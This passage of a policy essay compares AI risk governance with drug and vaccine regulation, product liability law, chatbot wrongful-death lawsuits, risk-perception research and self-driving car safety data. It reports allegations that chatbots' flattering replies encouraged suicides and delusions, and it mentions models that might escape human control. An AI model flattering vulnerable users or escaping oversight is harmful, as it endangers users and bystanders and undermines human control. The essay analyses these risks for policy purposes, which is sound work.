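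Drug law controls tests that could hurt people, since the FDA can block a human trial before it starts. A similar rule for AI could require developers to show that a hacking test is properly isolated before they run it. Developers run far too many tests for officials to approve each one, so it would be more practical to license the facility, as governments do for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Inspectors could check that the test systems have no route to the open internet, that someone is watching the agents, and that the company can shut them all down at once.

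## Consent, liability and public acceptance

Medicine usually gets consent from the person at risk, who takes a drug for their own benefit and can refuse it. A vaccine also protects people who don't take it, and occasionally harms them. The oral polio vaccine contained live virus, which could spread between people. Between 1980 and 1994 it paralysed about eight Americans a year, including some who had not taken it but were relatives or other contacts of people who had. Polio no longer spread naturally in the United States by then. By 2000 the country had switched to an injected vaccine, which cannot spread.

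With AI models, harm to people who never used the product is a much larger part of the problem.

### Adding up gains or protecting individuals

Suppose a release gives a million users $100 of benefit each and kills five bystanders. If a life is valued at $10 million, the gain is $100 million and the loss is $50 million, so someone who simply adds up gains and losses would approve the release. The bystanders' families could object that the gains go only to the users, and that a person has a claim not to be put in serious danger for other people's convenience, however many others benefit.

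Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts from a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström argues that a developer releasing a model that might escape human control has even more reason to hold back. The possible loss is far larger, nobody can reliably estimate its probability, and the developer, unlike the driver, does not first ask the people at risk.

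The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had given an opposing answer in 2023. He would accept at most a 2% risk of extinction from AI development, a limit he called his "Faust parameter". He reasoned that AI might save humanity from other threats to its survival. Häggström doesn't name a limit, but he judges the present risk to be well above 10% and thinks developers should have to prove otherwise. He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases to 2% would mean limiting the risk from each to about one in 1,700.

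Asking everyone's permission doesn't work either. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out that informed consent would require giving each affected person a veto, which would stop every large project. Häggström accepts this and proposes democratic consent instead, through elections in which well-informed voters make AI risk a central issue. That would be better than leaving the decision to a few executives, but a US election would represent only Americans, who are about 4% of the people an American model could put at risk.

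Some philosophers have looked for a test between summing everyone's benefits and harms and letting any person at risk veto a policy. Johann Frick argued in 2015 that a risky policy can be acceptable if it improves each person's prospects beforehand, even when someone is certain to die of it. A childhood vaccine passes because, before anyone knows which child it will hurt, every child is safer with it. Hansson proposed that people may impose a risk on someone if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but nearly everyone gains from roads.

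The release that kills five bystanders is wrong by either test if the bystanders get nothing from it. It may be acceptable if they also benefit, for example if the same model repairs the software their hospital runs on. The developer would then have to show that outsiders as a group gain more than they lose, which is harder than showing that total benefits exceed total harm.

The main reply to Häggström is that holding a technology back also imposes a risk without consent. If a model would have sped up a cure, the patients who die waiting for the cure never agreed to the delay. Someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will give this reply less weight. The reply has full weight in Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with surgery, where every death counts equally.

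### What courts ask about a dangerous product

Most American states hold a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The rule comes from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. Comment k to that section makes an exception for products that are "unavoidably unsafe". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which often did serious damage but prevented a disease that is almost always fatal. The comment treats such a product as not defective if the manufacturer prepares it properly and gives a proper warning.

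California's Supreme Court extended this protection to all prescription drugs in 1988. Many other states decide drug by drug whether the benefits justify it. An AI developer would struggle to qualify, because the protection is for products that nobody yet knows how to make safe. OpenAI estimated that one update cut the rate of poor replies in conversations about suicide by about two-thirds, so it is hard to argue that the earlier rate was unavoidable.

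For most other products, courts use a risk-utility test, which asks whether a design's benefits outweigh its dangers. They usually compare the design with a safer one the maker could have used. Suppose that each year a chatbot gives its users benefits worth $10 billion and its flattery causes ten deaths. A less flattering version would prevent eight of those deaths but cost users $20 million in lost enjoyment. If each life is valued at $10 million, the chatbot's total benefit is 100 times its total harm, but the design is still defective because the safer version would have prevented $80 million of harm at a cost of $20 million.

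The benefit to millions of other users is a weak defence when a safer version would have kept nearly all of it. In California, once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises the problem that nobody can trace a chatbot's reply to a particular piece of programming. But a plaintiff may not need to, because OpenAI showed that a safer alternative existed when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days and restored the previous version.

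A maker must also warn of dangers it knows about or should know about. Drug companies usually satisfy this duty by warning the doctor, who decides with the patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man of 39 had become paralysed after taking the oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic, where no doctor advised him individually. The vaccine's risk of causing paralysis was roughly one in a million. The court noted that the risk of catching polio without the vaccine was about the same at his age, so he had a real choice and the company should have made sure he was warned. The vaccine's value to the country did not remove that duty. Chatbot users are in a similar position, since they get the product without going through a doctor.

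Government approval of a product doesn't necessarily protect its maker from liability. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld an award to a musician who had lost an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, although the FDA had approved the warning on the drug's label. A law that required approval for AI models would probably leave developers open to lawsuits too, unless Congress decided otherwise.

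### Paying the few who are hurt

In the early 1980s, parents brought many lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine. Some manufacturers stopped making it, and the price of a dose rose from well under a dollar to more than $11 by 1986, mostly to cover legal costs. Congress responded that year with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which set up a compensation programme.

In the United States, a family must apply to the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program before it can sue a vaccine's manufacturer. The family doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The programme keeps a table of injuries and time limits, and presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury if it appears within the limit. For rotavirus vaccines, the table includes the bowel obstruction that led to RotaShield's withdrawal, if it begins within 21 days of the first or second dose. The programme pays medical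 costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, or $250,000 for a death. A tax on each dose, of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents, funds the awards.

The programme has paid out more than $5 billion and made roughly one award for every million doses. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1986 act bars claims that a vaccine should have had a safer design. The ruling keeps manufacturers in the market but removes some of the pressure on them to improve an old vaccine.

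Compensation partly answers the complaint of the five bystanders' families, because the people who benefit pay the people who are harmed. But no payment can make up for a death, and some schemes are much less generous. Britain pays a flat £120,000, and only to people it assesses as at least 60% disabled, which excluded some people whom the AstraZeneca vaccine had seriously injured.

A similar fund for chatbots would be easy to finance. A charge of 75 cents a year for each of 900 million users would raise $675 million, enough for 2,700 payments of $250,000. Deciding whom to pay would be much harder, because at the worldwide rate of about nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, some 80,000 of those users would kill themselves each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Timing helps officials identify likely vaccine injuries, but it would help less with chatbots, which a person may use every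 day for years. A fund would work better for computer break-ins by AI agents, which are easier to trace.

### The chatbot lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company runs Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented personalities, and argued that its chatbot's replies were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage of the case and let most of the claims proceed. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before the case reached a jury.

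Lawyers still disagree about what the ruling in *Garcia* decided. According to National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the court left open whether the chatbot was a product. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, and at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's account is true. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive, but it doesn't bind them.

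The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include design defect and failure to warn. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT did not cause his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the chatbot, citing its terms, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm.

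The argument about causation is stronger than the one about misuse. OpenAI says that Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and a court will have to judge what would have happened if he hadn't used it. On misuse, manufacturers generally have to allow for what they can foresee, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be suicidal.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped *Raine* with 11 similar cases and put them all on hold until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The group later grew to 19 cases (The Lanier Law Firm, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*). Private plaintiffs filed four more in San Francisco on 14 October, and their lawyers expect these to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix,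 *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Plaintiffs have reason to hope for sympathetic juries. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to young users. The Lanier Law Firm, which represents plaintiffs, puts the California award against Meta and YouTube at $6 million. Those cases also concerned design choices, although a social media feed is easier to compare with an alternative design than a conversation is.

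Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight states sued it on the same day in October. The eight mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe. If a state can prove this, the product's usefulness is hardly a defence, because the company could have sold the same product honestly. Iowa has also made a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

### When the victim never used the chatbot

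Other lawsuits concern people attacked by ChatGPT users. One is about Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs say the chatbot confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. His reason was that related state lawsuits would not settle all the claims, not that OpenAI was at fault.

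The largest group of lawsuits comes from a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged the alleged shooter's account for planning gun violence, and the company closed it. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 other people sued in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that other staff overruled them because of the company's public image. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

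Since 1976, Californian therapists have had a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. In November, OpenAI told the court in the Tumbler Ridge shooting suits that this standard should not apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A general duty to report would cause problems, because false reports could far outnumber correct ones. If 90 people among 900 million users were planning an attack, and software caught 81 of them but wrongly flagged one user in 100,000, police would get about 9,000 false reports, or 111 for each correct one. The plaintiffs have a narrower case, because they say that trained people had already read the conversations and found the threat credible.

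In lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it isn't responsible for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On 25 November it was again asking the court to dismiss the claims, now amended (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

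### Whether anyone has argued from the benefits

OpenAI's reported defences rest on causation, misuse, the terms of service and the legal status of ChatGPT. They do not include the argument that benefits to other users justify the harm. Outside court, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) opens with the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week, for example to learn skills or navigate a health system. It also reports on the lawsuits, but does not offer those benefits as a response to them. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), which discusses *Raine*, does not mention benefits to other users.

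OpenAI has good reasons to avoid arguing in court that ChatGPT's benefits outweigh its harms. A jury would probably find the argument callous, and it would give the plaintiffs reason to ask which benefits depended on the feature that caused the harm. But if a California court treats ChatGPT as a product and finds that its design caused a death, OpenAI may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

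The families have spoken publicly about AI's benefits. Charbel Habib, one of the October plaintiffs, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide, said that AI would help to cure cancer but asked what purpose it served in talking to children (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Adam Raine's father told senators in written answers that there was "simply no benefit or value" in letting dangerous conversations continue when the risk was so high (Raine, 2025).

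Like drug regulators, both fathers distinguish between groups of people and between uses. A cancer researcher can benefit from a model whether or not a 15-year-old can discuss suicide with it. Limiting such conversations could still harm a teenager who has nobody else to talk to or who gets worse advice elsewhere. To weigh that possibility, a court would need evidence about what happens to teenagers when a chatbot ends these conversations.

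### Why imposed and unfamiliar risks feel worse

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use people's existing behavior to infer how much risk society accepts. He compared the chance of death per hour from activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity with their estimated benefit in dollars. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from those imposed on them. Acceptable risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit made about eight times the risk acceptable.

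If the same ratio held for AI, users who accepted a yearly risk of one in 10,000 for themselves would, as bystanders, accept only one in 10 million. But Starr's method assumes that people know the risks they live with and approve of them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon directly about 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought many existing risks were too high, which suggests that putting up with a risk is poor evidence of accepting it. But they did want stricter standards for risks that people don't choose.

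In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported how people rated 81 hazards on qualities such as whether the danger is new, visible or under their control. Two groups of qualities explained most of the differences. The first, which he called dread, combines lack of control, the possibility of mass death and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second is how unfamiliar and poorly understood the hazard is. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted the government to reduce it.

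The number of deaths per year affected the public's judgments of risk much less than it affected experts' judgments. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as signals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to much stricter and more expensive regulation because people took it as evidence that experts did not control the technology.

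AI has most of the qualities that Slovic associated with fear, so an accident involving it may cause far more alarm than its death toll alone would. That alarm may be justified. A count of past deaths is a poor guide to the risk from a technology whose worst possible accident has not yet happened, and people can reasonably object to an unfair division of risk.

In a 1990 study, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but could itself kill. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate a child. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000, but many people insisted on a much lower one. Participants became even more reluctant when told that only some children were vulnerable to the vaccine and that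 no test could identify them, although the overall risk was the same.

Ritov and Baron found that people judged a child's death from vaccination as worse than a death from not vaccinating, and called this omission bias. In 2003 Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb found much less of it when they asked the question differently, so its size is uncertain. The word "bias" fits this example because the same child bears both risks. It fits less well when a developer puts other people's lives at risk to benefit its users.

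### What polls find

Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults in June 2025, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, and 25% rated its benefits as high. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in March 2026, 57% said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% said the opposite.

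Specialists see AI differently from the public, as they did with nuclear power. In surveys that Pew published in April 2025, 76% of AI experts expected the technology to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Many of those experts earn their living from AI, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in who benefits.

Most Americans also seem willing to wait for safer AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But the question didn't name what would be lost by waiting, which made it easy to agree. Support might fall if the delay applied to a cancer drug, or rise if it applied to a model that could attack hospitals.

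People can find ChatGPT helpful and still think AI is bad for society, so heavy use of chatbots doesn't contradict these answers. Polls of this kind fall well short of the consent Häggström wants, because few respondents know much about the risks of any particular model.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best test of these ideas because police and insurers record crashes, and human drivers provide a baseline. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared allowing the cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, early release saved more lives in every scenario they tried, in some cases more than half a million. Cars that were only 10% safer would prevent some deaths at once, and experience on the road would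 help companies improve them.

At that time about 37,000 Americans a year died in road crashes. If cars that were 10% safer did a tenth of the driving, about 3,330 people a year would die in their crashes, compared with 3,700 if people had driven those miles. That would save 370 lives a year, but nobody could identify the people saved, while reporters could name everyone killed. If public outcry over those deaths delayed by one year a later fleet that was 90% safer and did all the driving, about 33,000 more people would die, as many as the first cars would save in 90 years. The argument for early release therefore depends on whether the public would tolerate the deaths in the first cars' crashes.

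The public may have limited patience with harms from a new technology. In a Chinese survey published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had failed to mention the dragging.

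Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors ended its robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. One crash provides almost no information about a fleet's injury rate, but this one revealed a specific fault in the car, which could move with a person trapped underneath. The company's silence also gave regulators reason to doubt its other safety claims.

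Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published much better evidence. In a 2025 paper, its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. By June 2025, after 96 million miles, the company reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer crashes with any injury.

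These reductions are too large for chance to explain, but outsiders have raised doubts. Waymo's own staff did the analysis. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder comparison. The engineer Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has long argued that the cars had not driven far enough to show that they cause fewer deaths. About 1.26 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so average drivers would have had only one or two deaths over the distance Waymo had covered. By the rule of three, a company would need around 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower death rate than average drivers.

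Koopman also objects to judging safety only by an average, since a car that is safer overall could still drive negligently in particular situations or shift risk onto pedestrians. In late 2025, officials in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times. Waymo recalled its software to fix the fault. A human driver who did this would get a ticket regardless of their record, and a good average does not excuse a fault the company can repair.

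Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with driverless cars, and most never ride in one. If the 92% reduction Waymo reports is right, pedestrians are still safer than before, so the cars don't shift risk onto them and pass Frick's test for them as well as for passengers. No AI developer has published comparable figures for the people that chatbots and agents put at risk.
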